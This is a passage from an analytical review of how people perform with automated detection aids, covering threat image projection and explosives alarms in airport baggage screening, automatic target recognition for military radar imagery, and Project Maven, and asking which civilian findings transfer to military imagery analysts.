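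Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, came closer to TIP by scattering the extra targets through the task. Students looked for letters hidden among similar shapes. In their fourth experiment, two target letters each appeared in 10% of the ordinary images, and most of the 50 inserted images contained the same one of these letters. Students found that letter in 78.9% of the ordinary images that contained it, compared with 70.5% without the inserted images. The increase did not clearly depend on feedback, which suggests that seeing more targets mattered more than the feedback itself. False alarms stayed very rare.

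In an experiment where all the inserted images contained one letter, students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that this was because frequent reminders of one letter led students to look first at shapes that resembled it. This implies that TIP may help airport screeners find the kinds of weapon in the image library but not an unfamiliar device. Becker and colleagues caution that real threats may vary too much for any practical set of images to cover. They also consider it possible that seeing many different weapons would help people find weapons in general, but they could not test this using letters.

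These experiments used far more artificial targets than an airport does. The inserted images raised the share of images with a target from 10% to 25% in Becker's first experiment, and to 44% in Chen and Howe's. At Buser's airport, the system projected an item into about one in 35 bags (2.9%). Psychologists would still call that rare, since the low-prevalence condition in Wolfe's experiment was 2%. Going from almost no threats to one in 35 bags may well make screeners more alert, but experiments that start at 2% or 10% cannot show how much.

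Inserting artificial targets has also failed to produce a clear gain in video surveillance. In *CCTV*, an experiment in the *Security Journal*, 73 people watched a 90-minute video of an industrial plant, and some of them saw a version with graphic objects inserted in the picture. The researchers found signs of greater alertness, but the effect was not statistically significant.

Direct evidence from airports is scarce. Buser's dissertation states that projected items raise the chance of detecting threats and increase motivation, citing a 2009 conference paper by Cutler and Paddock and a 2006 article by Adrian Schwaninger. Schwaninger's article, *Threat image projection*, appeared in a trade magazine without peer review. Becker and colleagues report a more relevant comparison by Catchpole and others, in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted TIP relative to those that did not.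 Screeners at the adopting airports also found the work more engaging. But airports that introduce TIP may improve their training or supervision at the same time. American performance data are also secret, so outsiders cannot check whether detection rose in the United States.

A convincing trial would introduce TIP at randomly chosen checkpoints and use covert tests to compare detection at checkpoints with and without it. TIP scores would not be a suitable measure, because practice with projected items might raise them without improving detection of real threats. TIP seems likely to have a modest benefit for familiar kinds of threat, but the size of that benefit is unknown without such a trial.

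TIP could also do some harm. Buser and colleagues point out that screeners who only ever encounter projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no projected item. But when a screener has just seen something suspicious, that message means the object is really in the bag. The researchers recommend frequent covert tests partly to remind screeners that a threat can be real.

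## How do baggage screeners respond to automatic alarms?

Screeners dismiss most false automatic alarms, but in two experiments they also dismissed about half of the true alarms on explosives that were hard to recognise. As a result, screener and detector together found fewer of these explosives than the detector did alone. A false alarm can also make a screener overlook a weapon elsewhere in the bag. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators, and most of the work with professional screeners comes from Adrian Schwaninger and his colleagues in Switzerland.

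### What an alarm is worth

Explosives detectors falsely flag 6–20% of harmless cabin bags, because their designers prefer false alarms to missed bombs. Most alarms at a checkpoint are therefore false. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from the Zurich research centre that Schwaninger chairs, estimates that 1–2% of the images screeners see contain explosives, almost all of them simulated ones from threat image projection and covert tests. With a hit rate of 86% and a false alarm rate of 20%, about 4–8% of alarms would be true.

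According to CASRA, most countries that use these systems have chosen automated decision, while some use on-screen alarm resolution, which lets screeners dismiss alarms. Under automated decision, screeners cannot cancel a search triggered by an alarm, but they still inspect the images for guns, knives and bombs that the detector missed and can order more searches.

### Who benefits from alarms

Huegli and colleagues describe an early experiment, published in 2005, in which Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan had students look for knives in simulated greyscale X-ray images. An automatic aid helped the students when it marked the right place, especially if it was usually correct, but they missed most of the knives when it marked the wrong place.

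Goh's (2005) related dissertation, *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task*, compared a green circle around the suspicious spot with a green border around the whole image. Participants made better use of the circle. After the aid was removed, those who had worked with it did better than those who had always worked alone, and the group that had used the more reliable circle benefited most. Eye tracking showed that the circle led people to look longer at the targets, which may have taught them what to look for. This is reassuring for training novices, but it provides little evidence about screeners who have depended on a detector for years.

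Liechty (2019), in *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability*, likewise found that when both aids were right 90% of the time, marking a location helped people find knives more than advice to "stop" or "pass" the bag. The benefit disappeared when the aids were right only 60% of the time.

Automatic detection helps some professional screeners more than others. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, tested screeners from two international airports. Experienced screeners were already good at finding complete bombs, and the detector improved only their detection of bare explosives. It helped screeners with less than a year in the job find more of both. Experience may not fully explain the difference, because screeners at the two airports also differed in their familiarity with automatic aids.

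*Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) reports a later experiment with 122 screeners that supports the same explanation. The detector added little when screeners were confident and performed well without it. At one setting, it marked only 21% of the explosives, yet screeners still found roughly four in five complete bombs. A good detector helped them a great deal with targets they found difficult.

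An explosives detector assesses material, while screeners rely heavily on recognising shapes and components, so the two probably have fewer errors in common than CAD and readers do in mammography, where CAD missed most of the cancers that readers found hardest. The possible gain is therefore larger, but it depends on screeners accepting the alarms.

### Dismissing true alarms

Hügli and colleagues compared three detector settings, all with on-screen resolution. The table combines the settings with the results in CASRA's summary.

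| Setting | Detector's hit rate | Detector's false alarm rate | Share of alarms that were true (PPV) | Share of alarms screeners accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of airports at the time | 86% | 20% | 0.3 | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 0.5 | 48% |
| Active for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 0.3 | 32% |

The first two settings have almost the same d′ (about 1.9), so they amount to one detector with a looser and a stricter criterion. The share of alarms that screeners accepted was close to the share that were true. CASRA links this to the cry-wolf effect, in which frequent false alarms lead people to ignore true ones. But a perfect screener would also accept 30% of the alarms if 30% were true, so the match proves little by itself.

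The alarms that screeners accepted are stronger evidence. With the first setting, they ignored about half of the true alarms on difficult targets. They accepted true alarms more often than false ones, so they weren't choosing at random, and they kept the team's false alarm rate about as low as with the other settings. But if screeners dismiss half of the true alarms from a detector with an 86% hit rate, its alarms lead to searches for only 43% of the targets. The stricter detector's alarms would lead to searches for 60% of such targets if nobody could dismiss them.

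I argued earlier that a radiologist who dismisses a CAD mark after examining the spot may be acting reasonably, but that defence is weaker for a baggage screener. An unnecessary search causes a short delay, while a missed bomb could destroy an aircraft, so a screener who can't explain an alarm should usually send the bag on. Participants in a simulator faced neither consequence. At a real checkpoint, the stakes might make screeners more cautious, but a much lower PPV gives them more practice at dismissing alarms.

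In 2022, Huegli and colleagues studied the role of difficulty by randomly assigning screeners to work without a detector, with a detector on easier images, or with a detector on harder images. They analysed data from 98 people. The detector marked 12 of the 16 explosives in each aided group. Screeners knew its hit and false alarm rates and had practised with it. The table's last two rows are calculated from the first two, and the final row assumes that screeners would have treated images without an alarm in the same way.

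| | Easier images | Harder images |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms dismissed | 42% | 54% |
| Explosives missed when there was no alarm | 60% | 82% |
| False alarms accepted | 13% | 8% |
| Explosives found by screener and detector | 54% | 39% |
| Explosives found if nobody could dismiss an alarm | 85% | 80% |

On both kinds of image, the detector alone would have found 75% of the explosives. Screeners missed far more explosives by dismissing true alarms than they found among those the detector had not marked.

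Some of the difference between the groups came from screeners using a stricter criterion for stopping bags when the images were harder. On images without an alarm, they stopped 9% of harmless bags when the images were easier but only 3% when the images were harder. For images with an alarm, the averages give a d′ of about 1.3 in both groups, although d<sub>a</sub>, with s set at 0.5, falls from 0.97 to 0.76. Screeners therefore seem to have passed more of the bags they were unsure about when the detector's output was most useful to them.

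The paper attributes the misses on unmarked explosives to overreliance on the detector. The evidence for that is weaker, because each aided screener saw only four such images, and those explosives may have been hard to find. In a 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, screeners found at least 90% of the bombs although the detector again marked only 75%, so they must have found at least three in five of the unmarked ones. Screeners evidently can notice a bomb they recognise without an alarm, but the lack of one may still reassure them when they don't recognise the bomb, as the lack of a CAD mark seems to reassure mammogram readers about subtle cancers.

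In the 2022 study, screeners' ratings of how much they trusted the detector did not correlate significantly with how often they accepted its alarms or passed bags that set off no alarm. Asking screeners about their trust would therefore not identify those who misuse the detector.

### When an explosives alarm hides a knife

The 2022 experiment found no sign that the explosives detector impaired the search for guns and knives, but none of the images with a gun or knife had a red frame. The 2025 experiment filled that gap. Huegli and colleagues tested 112 screeners and analysed the results of 99. The detector marked 48 of 64 bombs in every group and gave 32 wrong alarms. The groups differed only in where those alarms appeared:

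- In the first group, all were on harmless bags.
- In the second, all were miscues, frames around something harmless in a bag that also contained a gun or knife.
- In the third, half were on harmless bags and half were miscues.

Screeners had to click on the suspected object, so stopping a bag for the wrong reason did not count as a hit. The three groups' hit rates for bombs were 93%, 92% and 90%, which did not differ significantly. But the second and third groups' hit rates for knives were about eight percentage points lower than the first group's. The effect on guns, which are easier to recognise, was smaller and less consistent.

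The eight-point loss probably understates the harm on images with a miscue. Only half of the knives in the second group had a miscue in the same image, so if the other half were unaffected, the loss on the miscued images was about 16 points. But miscues would be much less common at a checkpoint. A detector that gives false alarms on 6–20% of bags should give one on roughly the same share of bags with a knife. With a 16-point loss on those bags, screeners would miss about one to three more knives in every hundred.

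That calculation doesn't explain why the third group, which had half as many miscues as the second, did no better at finding knives. The researchers suggest that screeners in the second group learned that a wrong alarm meant there was something else to find, while those in the third could not rely on this. If so, the third group's results better reflect real work, and the loss per miscue could be about twice as large. The researchers also expect more harm when weapons are rare, as Kunar's experiments with mammograms would suggest.

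Screeners had recognised most of the miscues as false alarms, so blind trust in the frame can't explain the missed knives. They may have treated a bag as dealt with once they had resolved the alarm, or the frame may have drawn their attention away from the rest of the image. Response times did not differ significantly between the groups, and the experiment didn't track eye movements, so it can't show which explanation is right.

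### Should screeners be able to dismiss alarms?

The case for automated decision is strong where the airport can manage the extra searches. In the experiments by Hättenschwiler and colleagues, it led to better detection than on-screen resolution or no detector, with slightly more false alarms. In the calculation from the 2022 study, removing screeners' right to dismiss alarms would have raised the share of explosives found by 31 percentage points on the easier images and about 40 on the harder ones, and sent roughly eight more of every hundred harmless bags to secondary search.

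Automated decision also makes miscues less dangerous. If a detector marks a harmless object in a bag that contains a knife, the search that follows may still find the knife.

The main objection is that resolving alarms could lengthen queues. CASRA cites computer simulations suggesting that a checkpoint could resolve alarms on 5% of bags without more staff, but that 20% would be too many. Reducing false alarms therefore helps more than making screeners slightly better at dismissing them. In 2021, some updated multi-view systems already combined hit rates above 80% with false alarm rates below 10%. Airports and manufacturers expected computed tomography (CT) systems, which build a three-dimensional image, to bring false alarm rates below 5%.

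Hügli and colleagues recommend giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond to alarms when the PPV is below 0.5, and CASRA specifies that they should send every bag that triggers an alarm to secondary search. In practice, the PPV is below 0.5 at every checkpoint. Even a detector with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% would have a PPV of only 14–25% if 1–2% of images contained explosives.

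After the miscue experiment, CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34* (2025) advised screeners to inspect the whole image whenever there is an alarm. This takes little extra effort, but none of the experiments described here tested it, and general warnings about machine errors did little to help mammogram readers. The journal article on the same experiment goes further and recommends additional examination of every bag with an explosives alarm. This is safer because it works even when a tired screener forgets to look beyond the frame.

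Another compromise is a fixed procedure for deciding whether an alarm is true. The US Transportation Security Administration has such a protocol, according to a National Academies report. Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger (2018) conclude in *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage* that a protocol could improve screeners' d′ with three-dimensional images. A protocol might make screeners dismiss alarms more carefully, but a screener who can't recognise an explosive could follow every step and still dismiss a true alarm.

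### Evidence from checkpoints, and detectors that recognise weapons

Almost no field evidence on alarms is public. The covert tests at the airport in Buser's study don't help, because the airport had no explosives detectors. Regulators could get good evidence by randomly assigning some checkpoints to automated decision and others to on-screen resolution, then running the same covert tests at both. They would have to count weapons as well as explosives, because better detection of one could hide worse detection of the other.

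The experiments differ from real work in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Explosives appeared in 4% of the images in the 2022 study and 12% in the 2025 study, several times as often as at a checkpoint. Sessions lasted an hour or an hour and a half, which is too short to show how years of false alarms affect screeners. But screeners at work have supervisors, rules and real passengers, any of which could make them less willing to dismiss an alarm.

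Newer screening equipment includes automated prohibited item detection systems, which recognise guns, knives and other objects by shape. Chavaillaz and colleagues reported in 2019 that airports were testing such software. A European Commission regulation (2023) allowed its use from April 2023, together with explosives detection equipment, to screen items carried by people other than passengers. By August 2025, the *Toolkit on Human Factors and Technology* (2025) from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, listed it among the screening technologies in use.

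In April 2026, the manufacturer Smiths Detection obtained European certification for a system of this kind. *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* (Bielby, 2026) reports that the approval covers "alarm-only" screening, in which people look only at images with an alarm. Hold baggage screeners already work this way (Hättenschwiler, Mendes and Schwaninger, 2018, *Detecting Bombs in X-Ray Images of Hold Baggage*). For cabin bags, alarm-only screening is a much bigger change than automated decision, because the screener can no longer find what the machine missed.

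The risk of checking only the bags that trigger an alarm depends on how good the detector is. In the 2025 experiment, screeners found at least three in five of the bombs missed by a detector with a 75% hit rate. Alarm-only screening would have missed all of those. With a detector that missed very little, alarm-only screening would miss few bombs, and screeners could spend more time on suspicious bags. Certification shows that the software meets a performance standard, but not how well people work with it.

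People's comfort with alarm-only screening is a poor guide to its safety. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had students search simulated subway baggage. In one condition, the students did not see the images that the machine judged safe. They disliked this when the machine was right 70% of the time and rated it highest when the machine was right 90% of the time. Even then, the machine missed one in ten prohibited items, and the students had no chance to find them. With only six people in each group, most of the differences in ratings could be due to chance.

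When the students in Zhou's study could see every image and a simple alarm, their d′ exceeded the machine's by about 70% at the lowest reliability and 11% at the highest. This fits the idea that people add less as the machine improves. However, the study excluded one participant for being less accurate than the machine, which makes the human contribution look larger than it was.

Weapon detection might reduce the problem of miscues, since the software could frame the knife as well as the harmless object that set off the explosives alarm. But each added detector also produces false alarms. If an explosives detector and a weapon detector each gave false alarms on 5% of harmless bags, independently of each other, almost 10% of harmless bags would have at least one. In the simulations, a checkpoint could search only about half that share of bags without more staff.

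It is not yet known how screeners search with these systems. In June 2025, CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* announced an eye-tracking study of this, but the analysis was not finished. On training, Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi (2025), in *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening*, gave 33 screeners either basic or detailed information about the new software. The detailed group knew more facts about it but was no better at explaining its correct and incorrect suggestions on actual X-ray images. The researchers suggest practising with examples of its decisions instead.

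## What happens when people search military images with machine help?

Marks from detection software change what people report in military images, but there is little evidence that they help practising analysts tell targets from other objects. Only one public experiment seems to have tested practising analysts with and without the marks. The analysts were more willing to report targets with good marks than without marks, and less willing with poor ones. Most other experiments used volunteers. No published accuracy figure for Maven or its predecessors seems to measure the combined performance of analyst and software.

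Much of the research concerns synthetic aperture radar, which produces detailed images from a long distance, through cloud and at night. The images don't look like photographs and are hard to interpret. Military engineers call the software that searches them automatic target recognition.

### Radar analysts in the Israeli Air Force

Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007), in *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*, tested 12 expert radar analysts from the Israeli Air Force. Each image contained 10 to 18 objects, some targets and the rest distractors, and the analysts clicked on every object they thought was a target. In some blocks of 12 images, red rectangles marked the objects a simulated recognition system picked out. The researchers told the analysts what share of the marks was correct. For comparison, the analysts also judged mirror images of the same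 scenes without marks.

| Share of marks that were correct | Targets found, without and with marks | False alarms, without and with marks | d′ calculated from these averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58%, 71% | 18%, 27% | 1.12, 1.16 |
| 50% | 69%, 69% | 24%, 23% | 1.22, 1.21 |
| 33% | 66%, 52% | 26%, 21% | 1.06, 0.87 |

With the best marks, the analysts found 13 more targets in every hundred but also raised more false alarms. With the worst marks, they found 13 or 14 fewer than they did unaided. Setter and colleagues conclude that the marks changed the analysts' decision criterion but not their ability. The first two rows fit that conclusion well. In the third row d′ also drops, and with only 12 analysts and 12 images per block, the experiment could easily have missed a real loss of ability. The paper's d′ figures can't resolve the question, because the values for each condition contradict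 the signs of the differences beside them.

The paper doesn't give separate hit rates for marked and unmarked targets, so it's also unclear which kind the analysts missed. They may have dismissed correct marks, as baggage screeners do with true alarms, or overlooked unmarked targets, as mammogram readers do with unmarked cancers.

The 33% condition is not much like real work. A mark is evidence for a target only if marked objects are more likely to be targets than the average object. If half the objects in these images were targets, a mark that was right a third of the time was evidence that the marked object was not a target, and the analysts had good reason to become stricter about calling it one. In a real search, where targets are rare, a detector that was right a third of the time would be excellent. At airports, probably fewer than one alarm in ten is correct.

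The researchers recommend telling analysts accurately how reliable a system is. This has some support, since the analysts in the experiment responded to the percentages they were given. The researchers also suggest showing a confidence level for each object, so that analysts can relax their criterion only where the software is likely to be right. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, and showing a similar number made no difference when people judged patterns of dots.

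### Looking for a missile launcher

A US Air Force experiment provides a sound comparison of aided and unaided search, but its participants were not analysts. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) describes the experiment, which recruited 12 volunteers at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. None had operational experience with radar, although nine had taken part in similar experiments. Every image showed a Scud missile launcher, a large German truck that resembled it and a smaller Soviet van. The volunteers had to click on the launcher and rate their confidence from 1 to 6.

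The volunteers judged 180 images with boxes around four suspicious spots and the same 180 without boxes. The detection software had picked out as many as 51 spots in an image, but the researchers kept only the top four because earlier studies suggested that people would not tolerate more than four false alarms.

They found the launcher in 79% of the images with the boxes and 79% without them. They took about as long either way, but their average confidence rose from 4.1 to 4.4. See and colleagues then divided the aided images by what the boxes had captured:

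| Condition | Launcher found | Confidence | Time for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 79% | 4.1 | 5.5 seconds |
| Boxes, none on a vehicle | 71% | 3.9 | 8.3 seconds |
| Boxes on the launcher and the truck | 80% | 4.7 | 5.0 seconds |
| Boxes on all three vehicles | 88% | 4.7 | 4.2 seconds |

These figures don't establish the report's conclusion that people do worse with entirely false cues than with no help at all, though it may be true. The 79% for unaided search covers all 180 images, while each of the other rows covers a different 60. If the images the software failed on were also harder for people, the volunteers would have done worse on them with or without boxes.

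The results from open ground suggest that the images did differ in this way. The volunteers found every launcher there when all the boxes were wrong, but only 86% when the boxes had captured all three vehicles. Wrong boxes are unlikely to have helped more than correct ones, so differences between the images probably explain much of the pattern. See and colleagues could have checked this by dividing the unaided results into the same three sets of images.

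The rise in confidence doesn't have this problem, because it also appears in the comparison over identical images. Confidence rose most among scattered trees and bushes, where the task was hardest. It went from 3.1 to 3.8 there, while accuracy went from 63% to 62%. See and colleagues count the extra confidence as a benefit, arguing that commanders prefer operators who believe in their own work. But an analyst who is wrong more than a third of the time ought to have doubts, and boxes that raise confidence without reducing errors could make a mistaken report more persuasive.

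### How accurate must the software be?

See and colleagues also reviewed experiments from 1980 to 1997, most of which found that target recognition software helped. They conclude that people gain most when the software finds at least 70% of targets and gives no more than four false alarms per image. The evidence for the limit of four false alarms is weak. In a 1986 radar simulation by Jauer and others, people found 67% of targets both unaided and with software that gave three false alarms per image. They found 90% with one false alarm per image and 93% with none. In Fulkerson's 1980 experiment, the software always marked the true target, plus one, four or eight false ones. People clearly did better than in unaided search only when there was one false mark.

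Counting false alarms per image also hides how prevalence affects the share of marks that are correct. In Fulkerson's experiment, half of the marks were correct when the software gave one false alarm per image. If only one image in 200 contained a target, about 0.5% of the same software's marks would be correct.

Software that helps people name an object seems useful over a wider range of accuracy. In a 1990 experiment by Weisgerber and Savage, people identifying seven classes of ship in infrared images did better with the software's suggestion even when it was right only half the time. Random guessing would be right 14% of the time, so a suggestion that is right half the time still provides a good deal of information. In a 1991 follow-up, people had two to eight seconds per ship and did clearly better only when the software was right 70% or 90% of the time. The best version saved them about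 0.3 seconds.

Extra information from detection software can worsen results if the software is inaccurate. Entin, Entin and Serfaty (1996) had people search distorted scenes of black silhouettes, about half of which were targets. The software marked 90% of the targets and either 10% or 40% of the other objects. For each marked object, people could ask for the closest match in a library, that match with a confidence rating, or the three closest matches. Three matches gave the best results when the software marked 10% of the other objects and the worst when it marked 40%. In a second experiment, the software again improved accuracy, but decisions took about 25% longer, perhaps because people needed time to call up the extra information.

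In a pilot experiment reported in *Situation awareness and human performance in target recognition*, Entin, Entin and colleagues (1995) varied the situation they described to participants and found that expectations could raise the false alarm rate. Analysts usually know why they are looking at a place, so they may find a false mark harder to dismiss where they expect armour than elsewhere.

### Semi-Automated IMINT Processing

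In the 1990s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, built a complete system for analysts called Semi-Automated IMINT (imagery intelligence) Processing, or SAIP. The developers wanted it to keep pace with the radar planned for the Global Hawk drone, which could cover an area the size of North Korea in a day.

The software's detector found bright objects, and other programs measured them, compared the scene with earlier images and discarded the objects least like targets. A classifier then compared the remaining objects with stored radar signatures of known vehicles. According to *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997), the analyst saw the suggested vehicle type, a confidence value, a sharpened image of the object and the stored signatures that matched it best. This display gave analysts some way to check the software's answer, which a plain box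 around the object does not. They could also send the radar back for a more detailed image.

Novak and colleagues write that seven analysts and a supervisor normally took about thirty minutes to produce a target report, and that with SAIP two analysts and a supervisor could do it in five. That would cut the work from about 240 person-minutes to 15. But the article doesn't describe a test in which both teams worked on the same images or compare the accuracy of their reports.

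The five-minute figure was also a design requirement, because mobile launchers can drive off within minutes of firing and the developers wanted a report before then. Sisterson, Delaney and colleagues (1998), in *An Architecture for Semi-Automated Radar Image Exploitation*, allotted two minutes to the computers and two to the analyst. The paper gives the delay in existing systems as five to fifteen minutes, which would make the improvement much smaller than in Novak's comparison.

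At the planned rate of coverage, each image would show roughly 140 square kilometres. In the worst terrain, the designers expected 110 false detections per square kilometre, which the filtering might reduce by a factor of up to a hundred. Even the full reduction would leave about 150 false detections per image, so an analyst with two minutes per image would have less than a second for each. The classifier and a priority ranking would spare analysts from checking some of these, but only if the analysts trusted the software enough to skip them.

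Novak's accuracy figures are for the classifier alone. With images that resolved details of about a metre, it gave the right answer for 45% of test vehicles, and sharpening the images raised this to 73%. Recognising that a vehicle was not on its list counted as a right answer. Before the images were sharpened, it labelled 145 of 244 images of an American Humvee as an M113 armoured personnel carrier. An analyst with the sharpened image and the stored signatures might have caught many such errors, but these figures don't show how many.

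Aircrews tried similar software on radar surveillance aircraft in the same period. Riegler, Stewart and colleagues (1998), in *A Human Factors Evaluation of ESAR/ATR Integration*, collected questionnaires from four operators after demonstration flights, and one evaluator watched a crew work during an 11-hour flight. All four operators found the marks useful, and three wanted a confidence rating added. The evaluators did not measure whether the operators found more launchers. Four favourable questionnaires are weak evidence that they did, because boxes made the Ohio volunteers more confident without changing their accuracy.

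### Civilian trucks and friendly vehicles

The US Air Force's scientific advisers were not satisfied with the technology. Their study, Dougherty (2005), *Automatic Target Recognition*, concluded that the software could assist image analysts but not replace their judgement. In independent tests on radar images with a resolution of 0.3 metres, the algorithms could find 90% of targets with about one false alarm from natural or built clutter per square kilometre. At a hit rate of 50%, false alarms from clutter fell to about one per 50 square kilometres.

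Non-target vehicles were a bigger problem than clutter. At the 90% setting, the algorithms labelled half of them as targets, including 90% of those about the size of a target. Suppose an area contains 10 enemy vehicles and 100 civilian or friendly ones. At the 90% setting, the algorithms would correctly mark 9 enemy vehicles and wrongly mark 50 others, so only about 15% of their marks would be right, even without any clutter. At the 50% setting, they mislabelled a tenth of the non-target vehicles. They would then mark 5 enemy vehicles and 10 others, so a third of their marks would be right, the same share as in the worst condition of the Israeli experiment.

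Current detectors are surely better than these, so the percentages don't indicate Maven's accuracy, but the test conditions are still relevant. Dougherty warns that most developers never examined how well their software rejects non-targets, and a detector tested only on military vehicles and empty countryside will seem far more accurate than it would be near a busy road. The experiments with people have a similar limitation. The Ohio volunteers knew that every image contained a launcher, so they never had to decide whether one was there.

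The advisers also reported that analysts resisted the software, partly because its displays "often substitute one type of confusion for another". The advisers expected the software to make analysts more productive without reducing their workload. They recommended that an independent centre test and certify all such systems, including those that only assist a person, before the Air Force bought them.

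### What is public about Maven?

Deputy Secretary of Defense Bob Work set up Maven, a Pentagon team, in 2017 because drones were recording video faster than analysts could watch it. Pierson describes its core function as finding and labeling objects in images and video. Because people review the labels, the arrangement resembles on-screen alarm resolution at an airport.

Little public information exists about Maven's accuracy. The early error rate that Lawfare reported is for the software's marks before anyone reviewed them, and it is too old to describe the present system. There seems to be no public figure for the accuracy of analysts working with Maven.

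Scoring the analyst and the software separately would not fill this gap, because the joint result also depends on how much their errors overlap and how the analyst responds to the software's marks.

### The missing experiment

A convincing test would need practising imagery analysts, a comparison with their unaided work, and targets about as rare as in their normal duties. No experiment described here met all three conditions. Setter's met the first two. See's compared performance with and without the aid, but used volunteers and put a launcher in every image.

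Other military research covers parts of the problem. Ewing, Redding and Kettler (2007), in *Human target detection performance using synthetic-aperture radar imagery in a quasi-operational context*, measured how target contrast and background clutter affected image analysts' ability to detect targets under conditions as close as possible to real surveillance. They did not study machine help, but their work shows that analysts can take part in realistic tests whose results are public. Chen and Terrence, of the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida, studied fallible target recognition in a simulated vehicle where one person served as both gunner and robot operator. That job differs from image analysis because searching competes with other tasks.

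The missing experiment would be large but feasible for an air force. If one image in 200 contained a target, analysts would have to judge 20,000 images to see 100 targets. At SAIP's two minutes per image, that would take about 670 hours, or 1,330 hours in total to test analysts both with and without the software. Twenty analysts could finish in less than two working weeks. A hundred targets in each condition would be roughly enough to detect a change as large as the one among the Israeli analysts, but not a change of a few percentage points.

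Such a test would still not measure what the software adds by searching images nobody would otherwise examine. Dougherty found that the Air Force was using only a small fraction of Global Hawk's capacity to collect images, because there were too few analysts to look at them. SpaceNews reports that researchers at the University of Missouri used a neural network to help analysts look for surface-to-air missile sites across a large area of south-eastern China, and measured how long the search took. Speed determines how much ground a team can cover, but an air force planning a flight over the area would also need to know how many sites the search had missed.

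## Which civilian findings carry over to military imagery analysts?

Imagery analysts probably react to a detector much as radiologists and baggage screeners do, but nobody can predict the size of the effects from civilian figures. Analysts are likely to search less carefully in areas the detector has not marked, and to dismiss some true alarms when most alarms are false. Computer-aided detection failed to improve mammogram reading, but that result is a poor guide to how a modern military detector would perform. The gains from AI in breast screening depend on checks that armed forces mostly lack. The civilian methods of measuring performance carry over better than the results.

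### Three jobs compared

| | Screening mammography | Cabin baggage | Military imagery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who confirms the answer | Biopsy after a recall, cancer registries after a negative result | A search after a positive call, usually nobody after a negative one | Sometimes other intelligence or troops, often nobody |
| Does anyone hide or plant targets? | No | Smugglers hide them | Armies hide them and build decoys |
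| Targets | A few kinds of cancer | Guns, knives, bombs and other listed items | Whatever the mission requires, including new equipment |
| Viewing conditions | Standard views | Similar machines, varied clutter | Varied sensors, angles, terrain and weather |
| Prevalence | Under 1% | Explosives in 1–2% of images, nearly all of them tests | Depends on the task, with no public average |
| Time per image | Often under a minute | Seconds | From a quick look to a long study |
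| Other evidence and colleagues | Earlier mammograms, often a second reader | Secondary search | Signals, earlier imagery, other analysts |
| After a positive call | Further tests | A search of the bag | A warning, more surveillance or an attack |

The most important difference between the civilian and military settings is feedback. Lehman and colleagues could measure sensitivity because tumour registries recorded the cancers that doctors diagnosed within a year of a negative mammogram. A bag search settles a positive call within minutes, although a missed knife usually goes unnoticed. An imagery analyst may never learn whether a call was right, positive or negative. If an air force follows up only its analysts' positive calls, it can estimate their PPV but not their sensitivity, because nobody counts the targets they missed.

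Even an attack may not establish whether a target was correctly identified. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 strike near the Syrian village of Barisha. Project Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected the claim and never released the results of a second review. The software correctly detected a vehicle, but an image of a vehicle does not show whose side the passengers are on.

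Armies, unlike tumours, adapt to the software that looks for them. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who says automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. The article also cites Pentagon data published in 2024, which showed that Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's figure fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Current software is probably more accurate overall, but the size of that drop matters more here than the 60% starting point. A mammography clinic can test a detector once and expect similar results next month, while an analyst's detector may lose half its accuracy when the weather changes.

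Analysts also have more than a single image to work from. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Maven Smart System combines satellite and drone imagery with radar signals, electronic communications and other sources. This should help analysts catch errors that a baggage screener could not, as long as the other sources are up to date and don't all contain the same mistake.

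The missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 shows how that can fail. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. A preliminary Pentagon investigation found that the building had once belonged to the military base next door but had been fenced off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Defense One (2026). Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people, and notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports, citing a Bloomberg investigation, that an unreleased Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI, old imagery and staff cuts among the causes.

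The two accounts differ on AI's share of the blame, but both point to old information rather than a misreading of a current image. Experiments with marks and alarms provide little evidence about that kind of error and are more relevant to the speed of the process. Defense One argues that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can check each step, and Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes a similar argument about lost opportunities for verification. When a radiologist makes a doubtful call, another test follows before anyone operates. An analyst's call needs an equivalent step, but time pressure can remove it.

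### Why the findings might carry over

The best argument for transfer is that radiologists and baggage screeners have made similar errors, although their jobs differ in almost every row of the table. Both groups have dismissed correct machine output, and both have found fewer targets when a mark or alarm was in the wrong place. The cause therefore probably lies in what the jobs share. Both involve searching cluttered images for rare targets, with limited time and a machine whose alarms are mostly false. Analysts who search large areas work under the same conditions. Kneusel and Mozer treated satellite and medical images as one problem when they designed their soft highlighting.

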